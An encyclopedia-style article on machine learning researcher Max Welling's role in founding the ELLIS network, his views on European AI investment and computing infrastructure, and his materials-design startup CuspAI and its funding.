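# Max Welling, ELLIS and European AI policy

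## The 2018 open letter and the founding of ELLIS

Max Welling, a professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, helped found ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, and sat on its first board. ELLIS is a network of researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which computers learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. It grew out of an open letter of April 2018, in which a group of scientists warned that Europe was losing its best people in the field to American employers and called for an intergovernmental laboratory good enough to keep them. European governments have not founded such a laboratory. ELLIS is a society of some 2,300 researchers, with sites in 21 countries.

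He earned a doctorate in theoretical high-energy physics under Gerard 't Hooft, then moved to machine learning as a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech and with Geoffrey Hinton in London and Toronto. He later became a professor at the University of California, Irvine, and then in Amsterdam. His best-known work includes the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and generate similar examples, which he devised with Diederik Kingma, and a widely used network for data structured as graphs, which he devised with Thomas Kipf. He was programme chair of NeurIPS, the field's main conference, in 2013 and general chair in 2014. By December 2018 he was also a vice president at Qualcomm, the American chip company. CERN's *Welling, Max*, an earlier biography, lists that post beside a new one at Microsoft Research. He has since left both companies and co-founded CuspAI, a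 materials design startup, according to his more recent biography at Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

### The argument of the letter

The idea for ELLIS came up in mid-2017 at a summer course for AI specialists in Tübingen, Germany, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, which drew on a report in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. The group published its letter on 24 April 2018. A day earlier, The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) had compared the plan with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, founded when Europe was trying to win back physicists from the United States.

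The signatories argued that machine learning was driving all of AI and would therefore strongly affect Europe's economy. Europe, they wrote, was "not keeping up". The leading laboratories and the best places to take a PhD were largely in North America, and both North America and China were investing far more. The boundary between universities and companies was also disappearing. Companies now did a significant part of the basic research, paid better and gave their scientists a good deal of freedom, so universities everywhere were struggling to keep staff. Europe had the further problem that the leading companies were under American or Chinese control. US companies were constantly trying to recruit almost all of the top people at Europe's few remaining strong sites, and those who left were no longer there to teach the next generation.

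The letter's wording has softened since. On its website, ELLIS (2018) now says that "many of the top labs" are in North America and that "most of the companies" doing top research are under foreign control. An unofficial copy of an early version, ELLIS's *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, has "most" instead of "many" and "all" instead of "most", as do the passages quoted in TechHQ's *Scientists call for establishment of European AI lab*. The early version also lists American companies with research laboratories close to European talent, including Qualcomm, whose laboratory is in Amsterdam. The signatories accepted that competition for local talent was a major motive for such laboratories, but thought the laboratories also benefited a place by making it more attractive to researchers and by training people who went on to found startups.

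The letter's central claim rests on the signatories' first-hand knowledge of their own job market, as they were the kind of people the companies wanted to hire. It gives no count of researchers who had left Europe and no estimate of how many would stay if offered better terms. The signatories also stood to gain from the remedy they proposed.

That remedy depends more on people than on budgets. "There is no shortage of funding for AI research," the signatories wrote. They thought it was harder to attract outstanding researchers, who alone draw others of the same quality. Europe had few posts that could attract them, and the letter's examples are directorships at Germany's Max Planck institutes and full professorships at ETH Zurich. The statement about funding is slightly at odds with the complaint about low investment, unless that complaint concerns how Europe spends its money. That reading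 would fit the signatories' wish for generous packages for a small number of people.

They proposed an intergovernmental organisation on the pattern of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), with laboratories at the top academic sites in the partner countries. Its main features were these:

- Permanent posts, with a career path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor and a decision on tenure within four years. Researchers from other countries would form each recruiting committee, so that nobody owed a post to pressure from colleagues at home.
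- A European PhD and master's programme run with existing universities, in which doctoral students would spend at least a year at a second site.
- Freedom to divide one's time between ELLIS and a university or company laboratory, with open publication of any joint research that used public money.
- Freedom to found startups. ELLIS would take a modest share and claim no further rights as long as the company was formed in a partner country, and founders could take leave and use ELLIS facilities for a time.

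Each site was to be at least as large as a major Max Planck institute, which the signatories put at around €100 million for infrastructure, plus an annual budget rising to €30 million over the first ten years. Computable reported a request for six institutes of about €600 million to start and €90 million a year. The first figure matches the letter. The second comes to €15 million per institute, half the eventual annual budget, which would fit a gradual increase. The signatories wanted to begin in 2018 because they considered existing funding structures too slow.

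### Welling's part

Welling belonged to the group from early on, but nothing indicates that he led it or was the letter's main author. Computable named him and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, among those involved. According to the same article, another Amsterdam professor, Arnold Smeulders, led the campaign to fund a Dutch branch. He sought €100 million and hoped that the Ministry of Economic Affairs would cover at least a quarter.

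Whether Welling signed on the first day is harder to establish, because the letter on ELLIS's website carries no list of names. Cyber Valley, a research alliance in the Tübingen and Stuttgart region, announced the letter in English and German. The English notice, *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, lists the Netherlands among the scientists' six countries, and the German one, *Spitzenforscher fordern europäisches Institut für maschinelles Lernen*, lists the University of Amsterdam among their institutions. Both are consistent with Welling having signed, but neither names him. TechHQ counted 20 signatories, while Nature's *Europe's AI researchers launch professional body over fears of falling behind* (2018) reported almost 200 in December. The list probably grew in between, since ELLIS invited readers to add their names as endorsers. Being among the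 first 20 would be stronger evidence that someone had a part in the plan than being among the 200.

The society's founding is better documented. ELLIS (2018) announced it on 6 December 2018 at NeurIPS in Montreal and named, in alphabetical order, seven of the scientists who created it: Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, Zoubin Ghahramani, Sepp Hochreiter, Cordelia Schmid, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Schölkopf and Welling, "and many more". The announcement also named 13 companies as supporters, including Amazon, Google, Bosch, Siemens and Qualcomm, where Welling then worked.

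Welling then served on the founding board. His biography gives 2021 as the year he left, but 2022 looks more likely. ELLIS reported that a July general assembly had elected a new board, and it thanked four departing members, including Welling, for "helping to build it from scratch". Serge Belongie of the University of Copenhagen joined the board at the same election, and ELLIS's *American AI expert sets his sights on Europe* dates his membership from 2022.

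Since then, his roles in ELLIS have been scientific. In its annual report for 2025, ELLIS lists him as a fellow and as one of three directors of its research programme on geometric deep learning, which studies how to build symmetry and other geometric structure into neural networks. Jan-Willem van de Meent directs the ELLIS unit at Welling's university in Amsterdam, a research group that the network has admitted. The unit had 41 members at the end of 2025, one fewer than the largest unit, in Paris.

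When Welling received the Dutch AI Award on 4 March 2026, the jury credited him with "a key role in the establishment of ELLIS" and called him a bridge builder, the University of Amsterdam reported. This is the strongest outside judgement of his role, but the five jurors were assessing contributions to AI in the Netherlands, and their report is a tribute rather than a history of who did what in 2018. "A key role" still seems fair, since Welling was involved before the letter came out, helped to found the society and sat on its first board. Schölkopf has the better claim to have led ELLIS, since he was the society's president from its founding until 2025.

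### From a laboratory to a network

An intergovernmental laboratory needs a treaty and government funding. In the early version of the letter, the next step was a meeting of scientists and senior decision-makers in the summer of 2018, and the group reported discussions in several countries and contact with the EU. The current version replaces the meeting with a fellowship programme on a Canadian model and a joint PhD programme. Researchers could start both without waiting for any government, and ELLIS later built both.

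ELLIS is legally a non-profit association registered in Tübingen. Its members are individual researchers with one vote each, whereas EMBL's members are states. ELLIS then began admitting units. It had 17 in December 2019, in ten European countries and Israel, 30 in September 2020 (ELLIS, 2021) and 42 at the end of 2025. It has since admitted seven more, including units in Slovenia, Sweden and Grenoble, bringing the total to 49 (ELLIS, *Resources for Journalists*). Units must reapply after five years, and in April ELLIS renewed 25 of them on criteria that included scientific excellence, gender diversity and joint work with the rest of the network (ELLIS, 2026).

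A unit is much smaller than the sites the signatories had in mind. In the declaration for the launch of its initial units, ELLIS required each to invest at least €1.5 million a year for at least five years, and to put at least €300,000 a year towards network activities. The minimum investment is a twentieth of the signatories' ten-year target of €30 million for each site, though a minimum and a target are not directly comparable. Most of a unit's scientists already work at the host institution, so the growth from 17 units to 49 measures how many groups have joined and met the standard, not how many posts have been created. ELLIS fellowships are not new posts either; Welling, for example, is a fellow, but his chair is at the University of Amsterdam.

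Two ELLIS institutes, one in Tübingen and one in Finland, come closer to the original idea. ELLIS describes its institutes as independent centres that need strong, long-term support from national governments and should compete with the world's top academic and industrial laboratories. The Finnish institute, which opened officially in November 2025, has funding from the education ministry and a private foundation, and access to the LUMI supercomputer. But both are national centres that depend on their own countries. ELLIS's *Call to Action* still gave a pan-European laboratory inspired by EMBL as the long-term aim. ELLIS signed a cooperation agreement with EMBL in January 2025, but whether Europe should have one central AI laboratory remains in dispute.

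The PhD programme is the part of the letter that ELLIS has carried out most fully. Each student has two advisors, normally in different European countries, and spends at least six months with the second, half the time the signatories proposed. In the industry track, a company replaces one of the academic hosts. The first central round, in 2020, drew 1,339 applicants. ELLIS accepted 75 doctoral students and postdocs from these applicants and 50 nominations by advisors. In 2025 the programme took in 103 doctoral students. ELLIS's annual report gives inconsistent totals for that year, with 437 current candidates in one chapter and 578 students and postdocs on the opening page. The larger figure may include people who have finished or left.

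The published numbers do not show whether any of this has kept researchers in Europe, which is the question that matters most for the letter's argument. By the end of 2025, 58 students had graduated from the programme, but the chapter on the programme does not give their later employers or countries. Even a complete list would be hard to interpret, because a graduate who joins Google DeepMind in London has stayed in Europe but has also gone to an American-owned company, the pattern that worried the signatories. By 2021, DeepMind, Amazon and Qualcomm were all taking part in the industry track. Judging the programme's effect would also require knowing how many equally good students stayed in Europe without ELLIS.

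The available figures measure research output and the ability to attract people. ELLIS (2026) counted 804 papers by its members at NeurIPS 2025, 12.9% of the conference. This number is relevant because the signatories themselves judged quality by publications at leading conferences, but ELLIS selects members partly for publishing there, and many would have written those papers anyway. The doctoral intake is slightly better evidence. China and India are the most common nationalities among current candidates after Germany, in that order, so the programme brings people to Europe, but these figures don't show how many stay afterwards.

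### CLAIRE and the limits of a joint text

Researchers in other parts of AI responded to the April letter with their own, which the CLAIRE initiative (now CAIRNE) published on 18 June 2018. About 600 experts from across the field backed it, according to *Experts in artificial intelligence sign letter calling European action*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). CLAIRE's vision paper cited the ELLIS letter as a sign of the same urgency, but the two initiatives disagreed over scope and design. CLAIRE wanted investment in every area of AI, including those that owe little to machine learning. It also proposed a network of laboratories around a new central facility, which would offer visitors equipment and support but have no permanent scientific staff, whereas the ELLIS plan centered on permanent scientists at several sites.

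The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals as complementary and to coordinate, while each kept its own character. ELLIS added a passage about this agreement to its letter, explaining why it would not broaden its focus. The ELLIS signatories believed that learning-based methods were driving the current revolution and offered the best chance of reaching "human-level general intelligence".

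That passage shows why it is hard to infer one person's views from a joint letter. It is written on behalf of the signatories, but ELLIS added it after the first of them had signed, and it contains a strong claim about the future of AI that some of them may never have considered. A signature is evidence that someone accepted the general direction of a text on the day they signed. It does not show who drafted which sentence, or which points a signatory cared about and which they accepted for the sake of agreement. Welling's signature is itself inferred, so the €100 million per site and the treaty-based laboratory are best treated as the group's proposals.

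Welling made few statements of his own in 2018. He contributed three sentences to the announcement of ELLIS's founding, attributing AI's new power to deep learning, computing power and large amounts of data. He called ELLIS "the perfect vehicle" for Europe to become a major player and wrote, "To maintain prosperity and European values, Europe must act now." He did not specify an amount of money, a legal form or any rules for companies.

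## Interviews on investment, companies and European competitiveness

In October 2021, three years after ELLIS was founded, Welling discussed it in an interview with the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of Dutch companies, public bodies and universities. He said Europe was already doing very well scientifically but was in danger of lagging behind the United States and China, mainly because people there put AI knowledge to practical use much more quickly.

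He blamed companies first, saying that European executives talked a lot about the opportunities of AI but too few of their companies invested seriously in it. He had some sympathy for them because the sums were usually enormous. American companies were not afraid to invest that much, which he attributed to Silicon Valley, where investors would pay a great deal for new AI applications.

The signatories of the open letter, by contrast, thought that Europe had enough research money but too few outstanding researchers. The two views are partly compatible, since the letter was about funding research and Welling was talking about funding the use of its results. His praise of European science is harder to reconcile with the letter's complaint that the top laboratories were largely in North America. He may have thought that European science had improved since 2018. He was also speaking as an ELLIS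 board member to a coalition that included companies, so it was natural to praise the scientists and press the companies to do more.

Permanent posts are a sensible remedy for a shortage of top researchers, but they do much less about companies that are slow to use existing research. The people trained as a result could even go to work for American employers. Welling gave no figures for investment or for the use of AI, so although the interview is good evidence of his views, it does little to show that they are correct.

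More than 50 Dutch entrepreneurs, researchers and specialists made a similar diagnosis in late 2025. They told the economic affairs ministry that Europe had far less venture capital than the United States, that Dutch startups struggled to grow at home, and that AI specialists were increasingly tempted to leave for better opportunities (DutchNews.nl, *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive*, 2025). If they are right, the loss of researchers described in the letter follows partly from the problem Welling described, because researchers leave when nobody nearby will pay to use their work. But some of the experts were entrepreneurs asking for public investment, and nothing links Welling to their report.

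### Hotspots and a single social problem

Welling wanted ELLIS to help create "hotspots" that would attract both machine learning experts and companies wanting to invest in AI. He thought Amsterdam would be a good place for one. AI scientists would work there with businesses and with experts in other fields. This arrangement is looser than the letter's plan for laboratories with their own staff and budgets. He did not say how many hotspots Europe needed, who would pay for them or what Amsterdam lacked, given that it already had an ELLIS unit.

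He also proposed that Europe choose one social problem and aim all its AI work at it, and suggested climate change. He said that Europeans talked a lot about socially relevant AI but still had to build it, and that American technology companies would no doubt take up the challenge if Europe did not.

One of them, Microsoft, was already doing so with his help. Its research division had recently opened an office in Amsterdam and asked him to assemble a team there to work on molecular simulation. In the same interview he imagined a search engine for molecules that might find a building material made with CO2 from the atmosphere. His recommendation to Europe was therefore very close to what Microsoft was paying him to do, which is a reason to be careful with it as advice on where public money should go. The overlap doesn't make his belief insincere, and he later left Microsoft to build the search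 engine himself.

### Why universities and companies need each other

In Lab42's *Solving the climate problem with machine learning* (April 2023), an interview for the University of Amsterdam's AI building, Welling said that scientists who really want to make an impact need the business sector. One reason he gave was that companies often pay for research centres, and another was that they supply many of the interesting problems scientists end up trying to solve. He welcomed the growth in joint work and said that universities and companies had the same goal in AI, "finding the best algorithm".

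A university and a company can want the same algorithm and still compete for the person who might find it, which was the complaint in the open letter. They can also disagree about whether to publish the algorithm. Welling, then head of Microsoft Research's AI4Science programme, said that companies like Microsoft invested in machine learning because it served an important social purpose and would be profitable in the long term. Because he worked for Microsoft, his statement is weak evidence of the company's motives.

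He was already running such partnerships before he joined Microsoft, which is better evidence that he believed in them. In April 2017 the University of Amsterdam (2017) and the German company Bosch opened Delta Lab, a deep learning laboratory for ten PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, and Welling attended the opening. He later co-directed it and a similar laboratory funded by Qualcomm, according to a biography from Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Canadian AI company.

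In 2023, his example of a profitable social purpose was removing CO2 from the air. Machine learning can help identify materials that bind CO2 and release it at a different temperature. He said more companies would start removing CO2 if fines made emitting it more expensive than removing it. This adds to his 2021 criticism. Some companies may be slow to invest in AI for the climate because nobody yet pays enough for the result. In that case, governments have to create the market before investors' courage makes much difference.

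For *Lack of funding leaves Dutch AI lagging*, an undated article in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, the journalist Vermeer asked Welling and two other Amsterdam professors, Frank van Harmelen and Maarten de Rijke, about the importance of AI for the Dutch economy and society. Van Harmelen pointed to Europe's strong history in the field and said that most AI publications still came from Europe. Vermeer added that Europe was divided, while a centralised state led investment in China and big technology companies did so in the United States. Welling also described strong science and weak investment in 2021, but in this article those points, and the headline's complaint about funding, come from van Harmelen and Vermeer. The article shows that Vermeer regarded Welling as a leading figure in Dutch AI, but it provides no firm evidence of Welling's own opinions.

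### From Scyfer to CuspAI

Welling has more experience of the market for AI companies than most professors. According to his biography at Underline, a website for conference talks, he co-founded Scyfer, a deep learning company that grew out of the University of Amsterdam, which Qualcomm bought in summer 2017. He became a vice president at Qualcomm while remaining a professor. From 2021 he worked for Microsoft Research. In 2024 he founded CuspAI with Chad Edwards, a British chemist who had been the commercial leader at Cambridge Quantum, a quantum computing company.

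CuspAI is the search engine he described in 2021. A customer specifies the properties of a material, and a generative model proposes candidates. Simulations then rule out the unsuitable ones, starting with simulations that need little compute and moving on to more demanding ones, until only a few candidates are left to test in a laboratory.

Every recent account gives Cambridge as the company's headquarters, though IO+'s *Investment of the month*, an interview from June 2024, places it in Amsterdam. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), describes it as founded and headquartered in Cambridge. The city marketing organisation I amsterdam calls it British–Dutch, with Amsterdam as its second-largest site, and in 2025 counted about 30 employees in six cities, including Tokyo.

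The money is easier to follow:

| Round | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, June 2024 | $30 million | — |
| Series A, September 2025 | $100 million | NEA (US) and Temasek (Singapore) |
| Series B, July 2026 | $450 million | Kleiner Perkins and NEA (both US) |

Kahn's (2025) *Fortune* report on the Series A also listed the venture arms of Nvidia and Samsung among the investors. The third round valued the company at $2.6 billion, five times its value ten months earlier. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026) lists Jeff Bezos's family office and the American chipmaker AMD among the new investors, as well as the British fund and its Dutch counterpart, Invest-NL.

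In November 2026, a Dutch website put CuspAI's total funding at €700 million (Baijens, 2026, *Max Welling over AI, CuspAI en de parallellen tussen AI en quantumfysica*), which looks too high. Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise* (2026) gave a total of more than $670 million in July. Dina (2026), in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, converts the $450 million raise to €385 million, and at that rate $670 million is about €573 million. Baijens may have rounded up a dollar figure and mislabelled it as euros. CuspAI could also have raised more money since July, but no announcement of a further round supports that.

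CuspAI's funding fits what Welling said in 2021 about American investors being bold, since American firms led its largest round and helped lead the one before it. It also shows that a company can take American money and keep its headquarters and much of its staff in Europe. But one company is limited evidence for either point, and CuspAI is unusual. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in the field, advise it, and it raised money more easily than most European founders could. Welling told IO+ that raising $30 million for a technology that did not yet exist had not been very difficult.

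The public investors have been more concerned with location. Invest-NL (2026) said it had invested partly to keep knowledge, talent and applications connected to the Netherlands, where CuspAI has a team in Lab42. Sovereign AI wants companies like CuspAI to grow in the UK. Sovereign AI, at least, has limited leverage. Tech.eu puts its usual investment at £5 million to £10 million, a small part of a $450 million round.

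CuspAI has also moved away from focusing on a single social problem. It began with metal-organic frameworks, porous materials that can capture carbon, although Welling said early on that they could have other uses, including in semiconductors. By July 2026 its customers included Meta and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. It had also started a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories to pool data, lab facilities and computing power. The founding partners included Nvidia, Samsung and three makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. Unlike a public programme, a company has to follow its customers. Still, CuspAI's method turned out to serve several markets, and a European programme devoted only to the climate would have had to exclude some of them or stretch its definition of climate work.

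### The objection about American employers

ELLIS began as a protest against the loss of researchers to American employers, and Welling was working for one when he helped found it. He had sold his startup to Qualcomm at about the time the idea for ELLIS arose. He later hired researchers for Microsoft while on the ELLIS board, so he seemed to be contributing to the problem he had warned about.

The early version of the letter, *Initiative to establish a European Lab for Learning & Intelligent Systems*, argues that American laboratories such as Qualcomm's compete for local talent but also strengthen the local research community. This reply to the objection predates Welling's later career. Welling was also doing what the letter recommended by dividing his time between a university and a company.

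His career supports part of the reply. He kept his chair in Amsterdam throughout, both of his American employers had laboratories in the city, and he left the second to found a company with an office there. In October 2024 he told Amsterdam Science Park (2024) that CuspAI had chosen the campus for its knowledge and talent, and that it eventually wanted to recruit students in machine learning and chemistry. This is a small version of the hotspot he described in his 2021 interview, and it also means that a European startup now competes for local talent.

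The reply doesn't mention what the university loses. In June 2024 Welling was spending one day a week as a professor and four at CuspAI. A professor who stays in the city but works mostly for a company has less time to teach, and the concern raised in the letter was who would train the next generation. Whether Amsterdam gained more from the American laboratories than it lost depends on how many researchers they hired from the university, how many they brought in from abroad and what those people did afterwards. The letter gives no such numbers, and one professor's success is not a substitute for them. Some of the signatories also worked for these companies, which gave them an interest in a favourable answer.

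### Interviews since 2024

In October 2024 Welling told Amsterdam Science Park, "AI has proven itself. But we are behind," and called for investment in AI for the sciences at the university, governmental and European levels. He did not say who was ahead, or by how much. In his 2021 appeal he had mostly criticised companies and private investors, but now he wanted public institutions to pay as well. The change may be smaller than it looks, because he was talking about AI for science, the field of his own company, CuspAI, which had announced its first funding four months earlier. More public money for that field would pay to train the people the company hoped to hire.

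Welling has become less hopeful about politics. In the same conversation, he expected climate disasters to make governments see the urgency and pass stronger regulations, which would help create a market for carbon capture. In early 2026, he said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials* that politics seemed to have a hard time solving climate change, "especially these days", and that this was why he had turned to technology. The remark is about climate policy and is weak evidence of his views on European AI policy.

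A passing comparison in the podcast also suggests that his view of European investment had not changed much. CuspAI had by then raised $130 million, which he called quite a lot for a European company, adding that other startups got even more soon afterwards. He mentioned a $6.2 billion funding round for a startup of Jeff Bezos's and said that people in AI for science were creating "a new bubble". Five months later Bezos's family office invested in CuspAI. His comment about a bubble deserves some weight, because founders raising money seldom volunteer that their field may be overvalued.

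His other recent statements add little on Europe. In July 2026 he praised the Dutch "ecosystem in AI, science, and high-tech", but this was in Invest-NL's announcement of its investment, where a founder was unlikely to criticise it. TWIML AI Podcast's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026), from August, is about materials and what AI researchers can learn from physics. Baijens's notice of a long video interview in November quotes him saying that we are in the middle of a revolution and mentions AI's opportunities and dangers, but reports no view on European investment or on what governments should do.

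## A central European laboratory and computing power for universities

In February 2020 the European Commission proposed a large central European AI laboratory. Welling opposed the plan the following month. "Machine learning and AI are a very distributed endeavour," he told Research Professional News, a research policy news service, which described him as a supporter of a broad network.

### The lighthouse dispute

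In a white paper of 19 February 2020, the Commission called for a "lighthouse" centre that would coordinate European AI research and be a "world reference of excellence", according to Research Professional News' *EU plans lighthouse AI research centre and industry partnership* (2020). Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020) quotes the Commission's warning that Europe "cannot afford to maintain the current fragmented landscape", in which no centre was big enough to compete with the leading institutions. The Commission wanted the new centre to host "the best talents in the field". Some researchers doubted that a single organisation could tackle all the challenges.

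CLAIRE, the second European network, welcomed the white paper. In DFKI's *CLAIRE, the world’s largest network for artificial intelligence research* (2020), a notice issued the next day, it said the Commission had adopted all the key parts of CLAIRE's own 2018 vision. AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) sets out the conditions in the network's fuller June response: the centre should not permanently move talent away from where Europe needed it most, politically neutral criteria should decide its site, and it should provide "much-needed, large-scale data and computing infrastructure". CLAIRE's chairman, Holger Hoos, called the white paper "a compelling blueprint" but wanted a balance between excellence and support for a broader network.

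Amanda Crowfoot, secretary general of the European University Association, wrote on 30 March that Europe should connect its digital ambitions with what its universities were already doing. "The challenges that we are facing do not need a lighthouse," she wrote, according to Research Professional News.

All three positions suited the organisations concerned. CLAIRE had wanted a central facility since 2018, the association speaks for universities that could have lost staff to one, and Welling sat on the board of a network that might have had to compete with it for money. Welling nonetheless described the field well. Particle physicists have to share an accelerator because no university can build its own, whereas machine learning researchers in 2020 could do much of their work on modest equipment, and strong groups existed in many cities.

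The remark was also consistent with the original plan for ELLIS. The Guardian had compared that plan with CERN but described major centres in a handful of countries, so Welling could want a large European institute and still object to putting it in one place. His one sentence doesn't make clear whether he would have accepted a central computing facility, which CLAIRE asked for in June.

### Talent first, compute second

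Two texts from 2019 suggest that Welling did not then regard compute as Europe's main problem. In *Kunstmatige Intelligentie en de Economie*, Welling and van Harmelen (2019) wrote that the Netherlands needed talent, research institutions, companies and capital for a successful AI economy. They labelled the paper an opinion, not objective research. They agreed with the 2018 letter that talent mattered most, and they saw the difficulty of hiring university staff as the weakest point. They also said that Dutch government investment in research institutions was far behind that of Germany, France and Britain, and of smaller countries such as Denmark and Finland.

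Their list of ingredients leaves out compute, although elsewhere in the paper they compared computer hardware to the engine of a car and data to the petrol. They worried about a shortage of people rather than compute.

The other text is Welling's essay *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He wrote it in reply to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Sutton had argued that researchers should concentrate on fairly simple methods that can use huge amounts of computation. Welling's answer, as summarised in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 143* (Clark, 2019), starts from the bias-variance tradeoff in statistics. A model with few built-in assumptions can learn almost any pattern, but it needs a great deal of data to find the right one. Strong assumptions reduce the amount of data needed, but the model will go wrong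 if they are wrong. Welling therefore argued that researchers can leave most human knowledge out of a model when they have enough data, but otherwise have to use that knowledge to fill the gaps.

His example was the self-driving car. He thought more compute couldn't solve most of its problems, so engineers had to build in some understanding of the physical world. Welling did not draw a conclusion about policy from this scientific argument, but anyone who held his view had less reason than Sutton to make a very large computer the centre of a research strategy.

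### The slides of October 2023

By October 2023, Welling had added computing power to his list of factors for success in AI. *Generative AI*, his Dutch slides for a talk to investors, lists six main factors: talent, computing power, data, ethical frameworks, participation by government and companies, and venture capital. He gave the talk at the FondsEvent, a conference in Bussum, near Amsterdam, run by the trade publication Investment Officer.

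Some of the material may come from a talk to a different audience. Investment Officer's *Friend or foe* (2023) mentions a recent presentation by Welling to Dutch politicians, at which the prime minister, Mark Rutte, raised AI's effect on the environment. The slides include example prompts for a joke about Robbert Dijkgraaf, then the education minister, and a picture of Rutte in a hat and sunglasses. The last slide is about whether the Netherlands can lead the way in AI, a question also better suited to a cabinet than to fund managers.

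Under the heading of the "bigger is better" paradigm, Welling put the cost at between €10 million and €100 million and called it very high. Then he wrote, "Can Europe compete?" The next slide gives the scale of the largest models:

- about 10,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, with the note "Monopoly NVIDIA"
- about a trillion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts
- about a trillion words of text, which he described as the whole internet.

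These are round numbers for a lay audience, and he did not give a source for them or specify what the cost covers. Dividing the cost by 10,000 chips gives €1,000 to €10,000 per chip, much less than an H100 cost, so he probably meant the cost of a single training run, not of the computer.

He left his question about Europe unanswered on the slide. By his own figures, money for one run can't have been the main obstacle. The signatories of the 2018 letter wanted about €100 million in infrastructure for each site, and European governments spend such sums on research facilities. It was harder to get chips from a single supplier and to pay for the failed and experimental runs that come before a successful one.

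Welling advised the Netherlands to concentrate resources in a "CERN" for AI, to "think European", with ELLIS and CLAIRE as examples, and to involve business. He also wanted researchers to have computing power, data and an ethical framework, and he briefly addressed regulation.

### Did he change his mind?

Concentrating resources is compatible with a distributed endeavour if the resources are machines. To train a large model, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and constantly exchange results, so most or all of them have to be close together, with very fast connections. Researchers can use them from anywhere over the internet. On this reading, Welling objected in 2020 to gathering Europe's best people in one laboratory and recommended in 2023 that Europe share its most expensive equipment.

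The slides offer some support for this reading. The Dutch word Welling used, *middelen*, usually means money or equipment and seldom people, and his next line recommends two networks. CuspAI's coalition follows a similar pattern by pooling computing power among scattered partners, but a startup's arrangements in 2026 are only indirect evidence of what its founder meant three years earlier. Welling did not write on the slides that he meant shared machines, nor did he specify where they would be or who could use them.

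He may instead have changed his mind after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. On the slides he called it a "game changer" and rejected the idea that such systems were just statistical parrots. Someone who had watched models improve mainly by getting bigger could reasonably conclude that a network of small groups would never keep up. Investment Officer's reporter wrote that the factors Welling listed were essential for "a centralised hub for AI research, akin to a CERN for AI". If Welling used those words that day, they are evidence that he had changed his mind. But "centralised hub" does not appear on the slides, and the reporter was careless with other details, introducing Welling as a postdoc who had worked alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a job he had left long before.

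The comparison with CERN does not settle the matter either, because people have used it for very different plans. They applied it to an institute with several sites in 2018 and to a single laboratory in February 2020. At a European Parliament hearing in March 2021, they used it for one big research infrastructure, according to Science|Business' *Call for a ‘CERN for AI’ as Parliament hears warnings* (2021). CERN itself has a central machine on which scientists from many countries do research, so either side can use it as a model. Welling's slide was also about the Netherlands, and he may have meant little more than that a small country should not spread its money thinly.

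The better of the two readings is that Welling meant shared machines, mainly because he named ELLIS and CLAIRE in the next line. That reading would put him close to CLAIRE's position of June 2020, which was to build the centre, equip it with large computers and leave the researchers where they were. He did give compute more importance in 2023, when it came directly after talent, than in 2019, when it was absent from his list of ingredients.

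There is little later evidence. In May 2025 Welling was due to speak to Dutch IT executives in Utrecht about what Europe had and lacked "to catch up", and what it needed to do. *What's next for AI in Europe?* (2025), CIO Platform Nederland's announcement of the talk, lists these topics but not his answers.

### Two newspaper articles

In late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, Welling, Snoek and de Rijke, all professors at the University of Amsterdam, published an opinion article in the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. De Rijke introduced it on his website by noting that developments had been rapid on the other side of the ocean and asking whether the Netherlands could lead the way in developing AI based on European values. The last slide of Welling's October talk was also about the Netherlands taking the lead. De Rijke's short introduction does not mention compute or a central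 laboratory, so it does not show what Welling wanted built.

A few weeks later, Snoek and de Rijke were much more specific in an article in *de Volkskrant* that Welling did not sign (Houben, van der Klauw et al., 2024). They and their co-signatories asked for a national AI infrastructure that would cost about €400 million to build and run. They cited research from Brookings, an American think tank, which found that commercial platforms had 29 times more computing power than university ones. They argued that without their own infrastructure, Dutch scientists would have to use foreign platforms, and talent would leave for places where it could flourish.

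Welling did not sign the newspaper article in which two of his co-authors made this proposal, soon after their joint article with him. His missing name is not evidence for or against his agreement, since someone might not sign a newspaper article for many reasons.

### Public computing since 2023

In April 2024 the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended a similar combination of shared machines and dispersed researchers. They proposed a distributed European institute for AI in science (European Interest, 2024). Nicole Grobert, who chaired the group, said it should provide "fair access to massive high-performing computational power", along with cloud services, funding and training for researchers in every discipline. A distributed model would avoid some of the pitfalls of "a single monolithic entity". Nothing connects Welling with the proposal, but it shows that the advisers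 considered central computing compatible with a distributed institute.

The machines come mainly from EuroHPC, a programme in which European countries jointly build large computers and AI facilities, including "AI factories", which are public computing centres equipped for AI. Academics can use them, but their governments have to contribute, and the Netherlands has been slow to do so. *Reken er maar (niet meer) op* (2025), by the Dutch research council NWO and SURF, which provides computing services to universities, described Dutch participation in recent years as too late and too limited. EuroHPC approved a Dutch AI facility in October 2025.

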